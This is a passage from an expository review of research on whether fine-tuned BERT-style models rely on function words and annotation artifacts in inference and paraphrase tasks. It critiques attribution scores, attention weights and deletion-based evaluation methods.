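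Du and colleagues also report an experiment with a planted quotation mark and a training method, LTGR, that discourages overconfidence on suspected shortcut examples. Both results support the general claim that BERT learns shortcuts from individual tokens, but neither is specific to articles or auxiliaries. The attribution scores support the narrower conclusion that the classification head often uses vectors at the positions of function words, including negations.

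### Preference for the hypothesis

Du and colleagues also recorded which of the two texts contained the top-scoring word. In MultiNLI, it was in the hypothesis for 75.8 percent of entailments, 94.6 percent of contradictions and 96.3 percent of neutral pairs. In FEVER, it was in the claim for 99.4 percent of supported claims, 99.9 percent of refuted claims and 83.8 percent of claims that the evidence neither supported nor refuted.

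Annotators wrote both the hypotheses and the claims, and Du and colleagues attribute the preference to annotation artifacts. Their model trained only on FEVER claims reached 67.2 percent accuracy, compared with 85.1 percent when trained on both claims and evidence and 28.6 percent when trained on evidence alone. But the artifacts need not be frequent words. In FEVER, the top word was almost always in the claim but was in the head in only 10.8 percent of examples.

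A model that uses both sentences could also give its highest score to a word in the hypothesis. The task is to judge the hypothesis in light of the premise, so the result of the comparison may well end up in the hypothesis vectors. The premise could then determine the answer without containing the highest-scoring word.

Elazar and colleagues found that swapping the premise changed 74.6 percent of BERT-base's entailment and contradiction answers. In Du and colleagues' study, the top word for the same two labels was in the hypothesis about 85 percent of the time. If the two models behaved alike, at least 60 percent of these examples would have had both a top word in the hypothesis and an answer that depended on the premise, which suggests that this combination is common. This is only a rough estimate, since the models had different heads and the examples were not the same.

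Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested RoBERTa on examples that probably contained artifacts. They took 300 SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. They used six kinds of change, with 50 pairs for each.

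RoBERTa gave the new label in 90 percent of cases when a contradiction became an entailment, but in only 42 percent when a neutral pair did. For the other four changes, the figure was between 76 and 78 percent. A hypothesis written as a contradiction thus seldom kept RoBERTa from recognizing an entailment, so a cue for contradiction probably does not simply override the premise, at least for RoBERTa on captions.

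The remaining neglect of the premise seems to depend heavily on the training data. Elazar and colleagues added MultiNLI pairs with randomly chosen premises, labelled neutral, to the training set of T5-large, another pretrained model. The share of answers that changed with the premise rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, and accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 89.3 percent. They found a related effect in GPT-3 without fine-tuning it. GPT-3 changed 92.9 percent of its answers with the premise when the prompt contained only instructions, but 62.0 percent when it was given three MultiNLI examples of each label.

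### Are shortcut examples learned first?

To study the order of learning, Du and colleagues gave each training example a shortcut score, which is the sum of two components. The first is 1 if either of the example's two top-scoring words is in the head and 0 otherwise. The second compares the final model with the model after its first epoch, or pass through the training data. It measures how similar the two models' attribution scores are if they predict the same label, and is 0 otherwise. Du and colleagues used the shortcut score to divide the MultiNLI training set into a shortcut half and a hard half.

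They then trained on one half after the other and measured validation accuracy ten times during the epoch. When the shortcut half came first, accuracy rose and the loss fell over the first five measurements. Training on the hard half then reduced accuracy and raised the loss. They infer that a model also learns the shortcut examples first when the training data are in the usual random order.

Part of this result follows from how they divided the data. If the early model's prediction for an example differs from the final model's, the second component is zero, and the example is more likely to end up in the hard half. That half therefore tends to contain examples that a model has not learned after one epoch, so its smaller contribution to accuracy within a single epoch is not surprising.

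The early model was also unusual because Du and colleagues kept BERT's own parameters fixed during the first epoch and trained only the added head. The early model had therefore learned only from the vectors of a BERT not yet adapted to the task.

The experiment does not isolate function words either. An example may be easy because it contains "nobody", or because the two sentences obviously describe the same thing. A cleaner test would pick out the shortcut examples by their wording before training, then track the model's accuracy on them while it trains on shuffled data.

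It is still plausible that models learn shortcuts early in training. Du and colleagues report that this happened even when they changed the optimizer, the procedure that updates the model's parameters, and their later survey cites a similar finding for reading comprehension. But the survey also reports that fine-tuning for more epochs can greatly improve generalization, so a model may not end up relying on the cues it learned first.

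## Shapley values on BERT and RoBERTa trained with few examples

Chen and colleagues studied BERT and RoBERTa models trained on at most 1 percent of a training set, using a method that removes words from the input itself. They conclude that such models improve by picking up stop words and other features unrelated to the task, or shallow patterns such as word overlap between the sentences. Du and colleagues, by contrast, traced their scores back only as far as BERT's last layer, in models trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs.

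### How Shapley values divide the credit

A Shapley value credits a word with the change in the output when that word joins the text, averaged over every order in which the words could join. The rule comes from game theory, where it divides a jointly earned sum among the players. Suppose the premise says that a man is working and the hypothesis is "Nobody works". The premise stays in place, and these invented figures give a model's probability of contradiction:

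| Words of the hypothesis present | Probability |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.30 |
| "nobody" | 0.70 |
| "works" | 0.20 |
| both | 0.95 |

If "nobody" joins first, it adds 0.40, and "works" then adds 0.25. If "works" joins first, it subtracts 0.10, and "nobody" then adds 0.75. The Shapley value of "nobody" is (0.40 + 0.75)/2 = 0.575, and that of "works" is (0.25 − 0.10)/2 = 0.075. They add up to 0.65, the difference between the complete and the empty hypothesis. Deleting one word at a time from the complete hypothesis gives 0.75 for "nobody" and 0.25 for "works". These add up to 1.00, which is more than 0.65 because both deletions count the joint effect of the two words.

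A sentence pair with 20 words in total has over a million possible subsets of words, so researchers usually sample some word orders at random and average over them, as Chen and colleagues did. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, stresses that Shapley values also depend on what replaces an absent word in the model's input, which Chen and colleagues do not specify.

The choice of estimator can especially affect how much credit function words receive. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) presents an estimator that gave less credit than other estimators to "the", "in" and "are the" when a model sorted questions by type. The paper counts this as a strength because people also give these words little weight when they read. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) warns against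 this kind of argument, since models need not reason as people do. Their BERT model for answering questions about a text kept 64 percent of its answers when they deleted the question.

### The deletion test

The deletion test with which Chen and colleagues chose among four attribution methods is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It deletes the top word, then the top two, and so on, and averages the falls in probability. In the example, deleting "nobody" first gives falls of 0.75 and 0.65, an average of 0.70. Starting with "works" gives 0.25 and 0.65, an average of 0.45, so the test favours the Shapley ranking. Their formula is:

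AOPC = 1/(U + 1) × Σ [ p(y | x) − p(y | x without its top u words) ]

Here y is the predicted label, x is the text, and the sum runs from u = 1 to U = 10. The divisor is 11 because the measure also counts the intact text as a step, with a fall of zero. The version in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this explicit.

For BERT on SNLI, Shapley values scored 0.82, attention 0.35 and integrated gradients 0.34. On QQP, they scored 0.61, 0.28 and 0.19, respectively. Chen and colleagues therefore used Shapley values for the rest of the study.

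Shapley values had an advantage in this test because they are computed by removing words, and AOPC is higher for rankings that do more damage when words are removed. Ju and colleagues point out that AOPC is the same as leave-one-out, a simple attribution method, when only one word is deleted. They compared three methods on a BERT model that classified film reviews. Leave-one-out scored highest when the test deleted words, with 0.54 against 0.48 and 0.47. A method that replaces words with plausible alternatives scored highest when the test did the same, and the third method scored highest on a test tailored to it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that one could search directly for the explanation that maximizes such a score, which raises the question of why anyone should prefer another method.

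But the differences in Ju and colleagues' deletion test were below 0.08, and the gap on SNLI is 0.47, so the built-in advantage may not explain all of it. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found that the ranking of methods within one model stays mostly the same after correcting for the range of scores the model allows. Comparisons between models are less reliable. In their toy example, perfectly correct attributions score 0.75 on a model that spreads its reliance over four inputs and 0.90 on one that relies mainly on a single input. RoBERTa's higher score of 0.86 on SNLI is therefore not evidence that its explanations are more faithful than BERT's.

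The score of 0.82 is also suspiciously high. With a divisor of 11, it means that the probability of the predicted label fell by 0.90 on average over the ten deletions, to at most 0.10. A model with no evidence might be expected to give each of the three labels about a third, so the deletions must often have pushed BERT towards a different answer as well as removing evidence. Ten words are half of a typical SNLI pair (Edin and colleagues put the median length at 20 words), so the score partly reflects how BERT reacts to such fragments.

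### From a few dozen pairs to a few thousand

Chen and colleagues trained models on small shares of SNLI and QQP. They tested each model on its own dataset and on an out-of-domain one, MultiNLI for inference and TwitterPPDB for paraphrases. The table gives the approximate number of pairs in each share and BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Share of training set | SNLI pairs | SNLI | MultiNLI | QQP pairs | QQP | TwitterPPDB |
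|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35.3 | 33.0 | 0 | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| 0.01% | 55 | 48.5 | 34.8 | 36 | 65.3 | 80.3 |
| 0.05% | 275 | 63.2 | 37.6 | 180 | 69.8 | 86.3 |
| 0.1% | 550 | 69.1 | 38.3 | 360 | 73.7 | 86.7 |
| 0.5% | 2,750 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 1,800 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| 1% | 5,500 | 80.3 | 58.8 | 3,600 | 80.2 | 85.2 |

"Few examples" is a loose description of the last two rows. The 3,600 question pairs are nearly as many as the whole MRPC training set.

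The row without training also needs careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues report that pretrained models strongly prefer one label before fine-tuning, which they call prediction bias. But the output layer is new and untrained at that point, so the preference may come from its starting values and reflect little of what BERT learned in pretraining.

### The top tokens by word class

For each dataset, Chen and colleagues computed Shapley values on 1,000 random test examples and kept the six highest-scoring tokens of each sentence pair. Using ranks was sensible because the size of a Shapley value is comparable only within one prediction of one model, as *Clinical information extraction for Low-resource languages with Few-shot learning* (2024) notes. Chen and colleagues then ranked the tokens for each predicted label by LMI, the frequency-weighted measure of association. The next table sorts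 the top ten tokens for BERT trained on 0.5 percent of the training data.

| Predicted label | Articles | Prepositions | Other function words | Punctuation | Special tokens | Content words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI entailment | a | – | and, is, there | full stop | both markers | man, woman, people |
| SNLI contradiction | the, a | in, at, with, on | – | – | separator | sitting, man, playing |
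| SNLI neutral | the, a | for | are, is | full stop | both markers | man, girl |
| QQP not a paraphrase | a, the | – | what, how, why, is | question mark, comma, full stop | classification marker | – |
| QQP paraphrase | – | – | your | – | both markers | quo, ra, best, trump, india, life, sex |

Articles fill only 7 of the 50 places, while special tokens fill 8 and content words fill 15. The QQP paraphrase list consists mostly of topics, and "quo" and "ra" are the two pieces BERT's tokenizer splits "Quora" into.

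Some of the function words are reasonable evidence. "How do planes fly?" and "Why do planes fly?" are different questions, so a model should attend to "how" and "why". The prepositions in the contradiction list appear alongside "sitting" and "playing", and may well come from false descriptions that put people in a different place or activity. Relying on "the" and "a" is harder to justify.

The SNLI lists contain no negations, but on MultiNLI the contradiction list for the same share of training data includes "not", "no", "don", "didn" and the "t" of "don't". BERT was fine-tuned only on SNLI captions, where negations are rare. The lists thus depend on which words are common in the test text and on what the model has learned.

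LMI strengthens this dependence. Under its formula, no token can have a positive score for every label, because a token that is more common than expected with one label must be less common than expected with another. Yet "a", "man" and the separator are in the top ten for all three SNLI labels. The published ranking therefore does not follow directly from the printed formula, unless fewer than ten tokens had a positive score for one of the labels, which is unlikely. The ranking may be an average over several runs, for example. Ranking by plain frequency would also put the same tokens under every label.

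The lists also don't show how often content words received high scores. Suppose 1,000 different content words filled 4,000 of the 6,000 top-six places, and 40 function words filled the other 2,000. Each content word would appear 4 times on average and each function word 50 times, so function words could fill the entire top ten even though content words held two thirds of the places. Chen and colleagues don't break down these places by word class. They also don't compare their results with plain word frequency or with six randomly chosen tokens per pair, so the chance-rate objection to Du and colleagues applies here too.

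### Do the gains come from these words?

The study's clearest example is on film reviews. Training on nine reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 49.7 to 60.3 percent, but the top tokens for negative reviews were frequent words with no bearing on sentiment. With 0.5 percent of the training set, about 100 reviews, accuracy reached 84.7 percent and the list for negative reviews began with "bad", "not", "no" and "worst". The early gain of about 11 points fits the claim that the model was using irrelevant words, while the larger gain came as words relevant to sentiment moved to the top of the list.

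That contrast is hard to reproduce with sentence pairs. "Bad" indicates a negative review in almost any context, but no word indicates entailment so consistently, because the label depends on how the two sentences relate. "Man" is no more relevant to entailment than "in" until one knows the other sentence. The absence of obviously relevant words from the SNLI lists is therefore weak evidence that BERT was classifying the pairs in the wrong way.

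Chen and colleagues also measured how far the ranking of top-scoring tokens diverged from a ranking computed on the training examples. For SNLI entailment, the divergence fell from 0.70 with 55 training pairs to 0.14 with 2,750, which they take as support for earlier findings that models use word overlap to predict entailment. But LMI scores individual words, so it cannot measure overlap between two sentences. Part of the fall could also occur with randomly chosen tokens. As a model becomes more accurate, its predicted labels match the true ones more often, so any sample of words will show more of the associations found in the data.

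To show that function words caused the gains, an experimenter would have to remove them and test whether accuracy still rose with more training examples.

### What the accuracy gaps can show

When trained on 1 percent of the training data, BERT was 21.5 points less accurate on MultiNLI than on SNLI. This gap could come partly from reliance on caption-specific function words or on content words such as "sleeping". MultiNLI also has longer sentences and more varied genres, which would make it harder for a model trained on photo captions, regardless of which words the model relied on.

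Some of the loss comes from the model predicting certain labels too often. According to the prediction-bias scores, the 1 percent model gave its most frequent label on MultiNLI about twice as often as its least frequent one, although the true labels are nearly balanced. With 550 training pairs, it hardly ever used one of the three labels.

More training data narrows the gap between SNLI and MultiNLI scores but does not close it. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) reports that BERT scored 90.2 percent on SNLI and 74.0 percent on MultiNLI after ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of 16 points. With only 1 percent of the data, RoBERTa scored 85.4 and 70.5 percent, a slightly smaller difference of 15 points. The choice of pretrained model therefore affects the gap about as much as a hundredfold increase in training data.

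BERT scored higher on TwitterPPDB (85.2 percent) than on QQP (80.2 percent), but its margin over always answering "not a paraphrase" was only 4 points on TwitterPPDB, compared with 17 on QQP. That constant answer would score 81.1 percent on TwitterPPDB, where 3,769 of the 4,649 test pairs are not paraphrases, and 63.2 percent on QQP. RoBERTa trained on 36 question pairs scored 81.07 percent on TwitterPPDB, and both this score and its prediction-bias score match those of a model that always gives this answer.

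The losses may also occur because the models treat two sentences as equivalent when they share most of their words. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) recast the task as filling in a blank and trained the larger RoBERTa on 512 examples per label. On pairs with high word overlap but different meanings, the QQP model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 51.8 before fine-tuning to 29.6 after it. The SNLI model's accuracy on a similar test fell from 64.7 to 50.1 percent.

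In one of their inference examples, "The managers near the scientist resigned" does not entail "The scientist resigned". A model that answers "entailment" because every word of the second sentence appears in the first gives too little weight to "near". Training on few examples can therefore also make a model neglect function words.

### Later models

In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested newer models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, by putting four solved examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning in the main experiments. They restricted which parts of these examples the model could attend to while it answered a new question. For Llama 2 7B, access to the content words (along with the answers) raised average accuracy over six datasets by 1.9 points compared with no examples. Access to stop words and punctuation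 raised it by 23.4 points, and access to template words such as "Answer:" by 31.3. Across three models and two entailment datasets, stop words helped more than content words in five of six comparisons.

This resembles the result of Chen and colleagues, but Bai and colleagues also found that the vectors at these positions collect information from the surrounding content words. A full stop can be useful to the model because its vector holds a summary of the preceding sentence. The experiment also concerns words in the solved examples, not those in the pair the model has to judge.

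The revised version of Mohammadi's study applies Shapley values to four recent open-weight models that choose between two products. In every model, prices, travel times and other product attributes received less than half the credit, and the rest went to instructions, labels and connecting words. For one question about flights, the attributes' share was 11.2 percent. No price or travel time in that prompt had a Shapley value larger than 0.4 in magnitude, but removing any one of them shifted the log-odds of the answer by 1.5 to 2.3. All four models also chose the better flight whenever one was clearly better.

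Mohammadi attributes the difference to how Shapley values average over incomplete prompts. Most of these prompts are missing many other words, and a price on its own means little. The same could happen in inference, where "soccer" in the premise may matter only if "sport" is present in the hypothesis. The Shapley value of "soccer" would then be lower than the loss from deleting it, and the word could miss the top six even if the model needed it to answer correctly.

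## Attention to function words before and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model's high scores for function words could be left over from pretraining. To see what fine-tuning adds, Jang and colleagues compared BERT's attention weights before and after fine-tuning on six tasks. On MultiNLI, attention in the last layer shifted strongly towards function words. They take this as a sign that inference draws on syntax, though a model learning shortcuts might change in the same way.

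### Counting the most-attended words

For each position, self-attention averages the vectors at all positions, using attention weights that add up to 1. Each layer of BERT-base has 12 attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel.

Jang and colleagues averaged the attention weights over the heads in each layer, removed the special tokens, and averaged the weights for the pieces of any word the tokenizer had split. For each word, they found the other word it attended to most and counted how often that was a function word or a content word. The table gives their results for the last layer.

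| Task | Function words, before | Function words, after | Content words, before | Content words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (inference) | 0.17 | 0.61 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.21 | 0.37 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| WiC (same sense of a word in two sentences) | 0.19 | 0.08 | 1.33 | 1.38 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 0.38 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
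| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

The paper's printed formula divides each count by the total, so the function and content figures should add up to 1, but their sums range from 1.46 to 1.90. The figures fit a different scale, not mentioned in the paper, that divides a class's share of the most-attended words by its share of all words. On that scale, a value of 1 would mean that a word from the class receives the most attention as often as chance would predict.

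The text is the same before and after fine-tuning, so both sets of figures should give the same share of content words. For MultiNLI, the pretrained figures require 1.37c + 0.17(1 − c) = 1, where c is that share, so c is 0.69. The fine-tuned figures give 0.70. On all six tasks, the two values agree to within about one percentage point.

If this reading is right, function words made up about 31 percent of the words in MultiNLI but only 5 percent of the most-attended words before fine-tuning and 19 percent after it. Despite this rise, the last layer still favours content words, and Jang and colleagues rank it as the layer of the fine-tuned MultiNLI model that attends to them most.

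The count also ignores the size of the weights. Suppose a word gives 0.90 of its attention to the separator, 0.04 to "the" and 0.03 to "dog". With the separator removed, "the" has the largest weight, so it counts as much as it would with a weight of 0.90.

### Syntax or shortcut?

Jang and colleagues expected attention to shift towards function words in tasks that depend on syntax and towards content words in tasks that depend on meaning. The six results fit this pattern, but the grouping of the tasks is debatable. MRPC and QQP both involve deciding whether two texts are paraphrases, yet the paper classes MRPC as syntactic and QQP as semantic, on the grounds that MRPC's sentence pairs often differ in function words while QQP's question pairs differ in content words.

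Before fine-tuning, the function-word figure was 0.17 on MultiNLI and 0.79 on QQP, perhaps partly because questions contain words like "what" and "how", which count as function words here. After fine-tuning, four of the six models were between 0.61 and 0.73. Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers the figure may therefore depend as much on how the pretrained model treated the kind of text in the dataset as on what the task requires.

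A shortcut could produce the same rise in attention to function words on MultiNLI. A model might attend more to "for" because it marks a purpose clause, or because it is more common in neutral hypotheses. Fine-tuning on two altered training sets could distinguish these explanations. One set would have its function words shuffled among examples with the same label, which preserves their association with the label but destroys the grammar. The other would have intact sentences, with each function word equally common across labels. A rise caused by a shortcut should persist with the shuffled set and disappear with the balanced one, while a rise caused by syntax should do the opposite.

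### Attention weights as evidence of use

The last-layer figures have a more basic problem. In the standard setup for BERT, and Jang and colleagues describe no other, the output layer uses only the vector at the classification marker. The weights that "dog" gives to other words in the last layer affect only the new vector at "dog", so they can't affect the answer. Only the marker's own last-layer weights can, and the procedure removes the marker along with the other special tokens before counting.

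The rise on MultiNLI is therefore probably a side effect. All positions share the parameters that compute attention weights, so training the marker's attention also changes the attention of every other word. Attention weights in earlier layers can affect the answer, but their pattern hardly depended on the task. The three layers that attended most to function words were always among layers 2, 4, 8 and 9, which suggests that this pattern comes mostly from pretraining.

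Even attention weights that feed into the answer may be a poor guide to which words matter. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give the example of a model that judged a film review negative while attending strongly to the word "waste". They moved the attention to different words, mainly "was", and the model's output remained 0.01. Someone who saw only the second set of weights might conclude that the model relied on an auxiliary.

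They also tested whether attention agrees with other measures of word importance, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For an LSTM model on SNLI, the average agreement between attention to the premise words and gradients was 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the label. Agreement between attention and the effect of deleting each word was 0.43 to 0.44. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.53 and 0.59. Attention therefore seems to be a better guide to a word's importance when the vectors have not mixed information from several words, and BERT mixes this information at every layer.

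Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak agreement but reject the argument from alternative weights. They argue that a trained model computes its own weights, whereas Jain and Wallace imposed new ones separately for each example. The model's own weights can still be one explanation among several, even if other weights could give the same answer.

To test this, they trained models to make predictions similar to the originals' but with different attention weights, then passed the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. However, the alternative weights did just as well on one of the four datasets, and none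 of the four involved inference.

Attention may be a better guide to which words a model relies on in inference than in tasks with a single text. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that forcing a model to attend equally to all words did little harm in text classification but substantially reduced accuracy on SNLI. According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the same study found that attention agreed with other importance measures in tasks with two texts but not in tasks with one. Jain and Wallace's figures show a smaller contrast. Attention agreed with gradients about as much on SNLI as on single sentences from film reviews, but its agreement with importance measured by deleting words was higher on SNLI, at about 0.44 compared with 0.34.

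A model can also need its attention mechanism even if the individual weights don't measure how important each word is. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that the weights are noisy predictors of importance, even for the vectors they directly multiply. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why researchers should use attention to measure importance when other methods were designed to score input words. Those methods also have problems, but they at least measure an effect on the output.

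### Context stored at function-word positions

If the classification marker attends to the position of "the" in the last layer, the vector at that position already contains information from the rest of the input. The same problem affects gradients taken through BERT's output vectors. Attention rollout, one of two methods that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as standard for transformers, is meant to correct for this mixing of information. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to represent the part of each vector that stays in place, and multiplies the results across layers.

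For example, a model might have two layers. In the first, "the" puts 0.2 of its attention on itself and 0.8 on "dog", while the marker attends only to itself. In the second, the marker attends only to "the". Using the last layer's weights alone, "the" scores 1 and "dog" scores 0. Rollout gives "the" 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and "dog" 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, with the remaining 0.50 going to the marker. Jang and colleagues did not trace attention across layers, so their counts apply to positions rather than to the original words.

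*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, August 2026) suggests how much information function-word positions can hold. The researchers ran 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties through two pretrained relatives of BERT, ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa-large. At each layer, they averaged the vectors at an abstract's determiners, pronouns and prepositions and trained a simple classifier to predict the specialty from the average. They did the same for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

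Content words predicted the specialty well from the earliest layers. Accuracy for function words started far lower, since "the" is no more typical of cardiology than of dermatology. Around layer 19, however, it rose steeply and came close to that for content words, because the vectors at "the" and "of" now carried information about the topic from the words around them.

The experiment shows that these positions contain the information, but a model may not use it. Averaging over the many function words in an abstract probably also helps, and a short SNLI caption has only a few. Still, the result adds a third explanation for the rise that Jang and colleagues found. A model could attend to the position of "the" to retrieve what the sentence is about, without using the article for syntax or as a shortcut.

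Results for later models give another reason for caution about the last layer. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, measured how much each preceding word contributed to next-word predictions in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2. Content words contributed more than function words overall, but word type mattered mainly in the early layers. Contributions through the last layer came almost entirely from the most recent word, whatever it was. These models may rely on the most recent word because they predict the next one, so the pattern need not hold for BERT.

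### Blocking attention to function words

Direct evidence that models use function words requires an intervention. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on Wikipedia text and tested whether they preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs where the other was ungrammatical. They excluded types of pairs in which a function word determined which sentence was grammatical. The model trained on normal English chose correctly in 72.7 percent of cases. Accuracy was 67.0 percent when the function words in the training text were randomly shuffled, and 60.7 percent when the text contained no function words.

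In the model trained on normal English, attention to function words was concentrated in a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4. In the model trained on English with shuffled function words, it was spread over many heads. This supports the idea underlying Jang and colleagues' interpretation, that attention to function words can help a model process syntax. But the training data had no labels, so neither model could have learned a label shortcut. The result therefore cannot rule out such a shortcut for MultiNLI.

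Yang and colleagues then intervened at test time, either blocking all attention to and from function words, which left empty placeholders, or deleting the words. The model trained on normal English lost accuracy in both cases, and lost more from deletion than any other model did. Models trained on shuffled function words lost little, presumably because they had never learned to rely on them.

Deleting function words generally did more damage than blocking them, even though blocking already hides both a word's identity and any context stored at its position. Yang and colleagues conclude that the positions of function words help the model process a sentence. As in other deletion tests, the broken sentences could also explain some of the difference. Either way, the loss from deleting function words overstates how much a model needs the words themselves. The same is true of experiments that delete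 whole word classes from task data. Blocking is not a perfect substitute, because its results varied more between training runs.

The same intervention could test directly whether BERT uses function words in inference. If BERT uses prepositions for their grammatical role, blocking them should lower accuracy on pairs like "The managers near the scientist resigned" and "The scientist resigned". If it uses them as label cues, blocking them should lower accuracy on pairs where the cue points to the correct label and raise it on pairs where the cue is misleading.

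### When content words drown out "not" and "all"

More attention to function words could also correct a fault in pretrained models, which often give these words too little weight. *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* (Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2022) tested pretrained models by having them fill in a missing word in 1,272 pairs of sentences with conflicting meanings, such as "All insects have" and "No insect has". BERT made the same top prediction for both sentences in 41 percent of pairs, RoBERTa in 34 percent and ALBERT in 43 percent.

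Some of these matches are not clearly errors, because Kalouli and colleagues also treat "all" and "some" as conflicting, which is true only if "some" means "some but not all". A second test avoids this problem by specifying which answers are wrong, such as "mother" and "woman" for "A mom is not a". BERT's ten most likely answers included at least one of the specified wrong answers in 73 percent of these sentences.

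They suggest that a strong association between content words leads a model to neglect the function word. For the insect sentences, BERT's vectors for predicted body parts had almost no similarity to the vector for "all" or "no". Less related predictions, such as "died" and "nothing", were more similar to it. The quantifier therefore seemed to have little influence when the missing word fitted the subject well. This explanation is based on individual examples, and vector similarity, like attention, does not show what caused a prediction.

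The models in this study were not fine-tuned for inference, and such training could teach them to use function words better. Jang and colleagues' function-word count for MultiNLI includes "no", "all" and "without" along with "the" and "in", so part of the rise from 0.17 to 0.61 may come from words that the pretrained model had underused. Separate figures for quantifiers, prepositions and articles, taken from layers whose weights can affect the answer, would show whether this is the case.

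## What models can still do when function words are removed

Removing words from the input tests which ones a model needs more directly than attribution scores or attention weights do. In most such experiments, removing articles, pronouns and conjunctions hurts performance much less than removing nouns and verbs. Negations and quantifiers are the main exception, though some published figures obscure this because they count "not" as an adverb.

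### A mask that hides as many words as possible

The clearest attribution result in favour of content words comes from Javorský and colleagues, whose importance scores are based on a learned mask. They trained one model for inference and one for paraphrases, then gave each a second network, the interpreter, which learns which words it can hide without changing the model's prediction. The interpreter takes the model's internal vectors for a sentence and gives every token a probability of staying visible. The model then processes the masked sentence, and training pushes the interpreter towards this goal:

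keep as few tokens as possible, subject to D(y, ŷ) < 0.1

Here y is the label probabilities on the full pair, ŷ is those on the masked pair, and D is the difference between them. For the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport", a good mask would probably hide "a" and "with" and keep "soccer", "males" and "playing".

Gradient-based training cannot adjust a yes-or-no choice about whether to hide a token. The interpreter therefore draws a value for each token from a distribution over the range 0 to 1 that can produce exactly 0 or 1, and training adjusts that distribution. A token's score is its probability of staying visible, rescaled so that the lowest score in each sentence is 0 and the highest is 1. Because the mask is applied to the input, the scores describe the words themselves, unlike those of Du and colleagues.

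Like nouns, verbs and pronouns, adjectives and adverbs scored high on average in both models. Javorský and colleagues also compared each word with the word it depends on grammatically, for example "the" with "man" in "the man". The table gives the average difference on SNLI sentences. A negative figure means the dependent word scored lower.

| Dependent word | Example | Inference model | Paraphrase model |
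|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | "is" in "Bill is honest" | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Preposition or case marker | "of" in "the office of the Chair" | −0.55 | −0.54 |
| Auxiliary | "has" in "John has died" | −0.51 | −0.67 |
| Coordinating conjunction | "and" in "big and yellow" | −0.48 | −0.74 |
| Determiner | "the" in "the man" | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Punctuation | "!" in "Go home!" | −0.53 | 0.24 |
| Object | "gift" in "she got a gift" | 0.25 | 0.12 |

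An article scored lower than its noun by about half the scale, and auxiliaries scored no higher than articles. The paraphrase model's score for punctuation is odd. Javorský and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training data, where some items have two sentences and count as paraphrases only if the other item also has two. If so, the model had learned to use punctuation as a clue to the number of sentences.

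These scores are averages, and for most frequent words the score depended strongly on the sentence. The gap between a word's lowest and highest score was wider in the inference model than in the paraphrase model. A preposition with a low average can therefore still score high in the few sentences where the answer depends on it.

The removal test in which the paraphrase model lost only 2.5 points gave a similar result when the two models' roles were reversed. When the paraphrase scores determined which 30 percent of tokens to delete from SNLI pairs, the inference model's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points from 78.4 percent, compared with 12.0 points for random deletion. By the paper's counts, determiners, prepositions, auxiliaries, copulas, conjunctions and punctuation make up nearly half of the tokens in these sentences, so the deleted 30 percent could have been almost entirely such tokens.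 When half of the tokens were deleted from both sentences, accuracy fell by 9.1 points.

It is unclear how far these results apply to BERT. Javorský and colleagues built their own six-layer model and do not mention pretraining. Their model scored 78.4 percent on SNLI after training on about a million pairs, while Chen and colleagues' BERT model reached 80.3 percent with about 5,500. The six-layer model also processes the two sentences separately, then classifies them using the average vector of each and the difference between the averages. In this respect it is more like the sentence encoders that researchers score by cosine similarity than like BERT, in which a word in the hypothesis can attend directly to the premise.

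The mask may also miss some of the most important cues. In the paper's illustration of the procedure for inference, the interpreter hides words only in the premise, although the annotation artifacts are in the hypothesis. The interpreter is also meant to hide every word that isn't needed, so if "no one" and "wasn't" are each enough for a contradiction, a good mask hides one of them, even if the model normally uses both.

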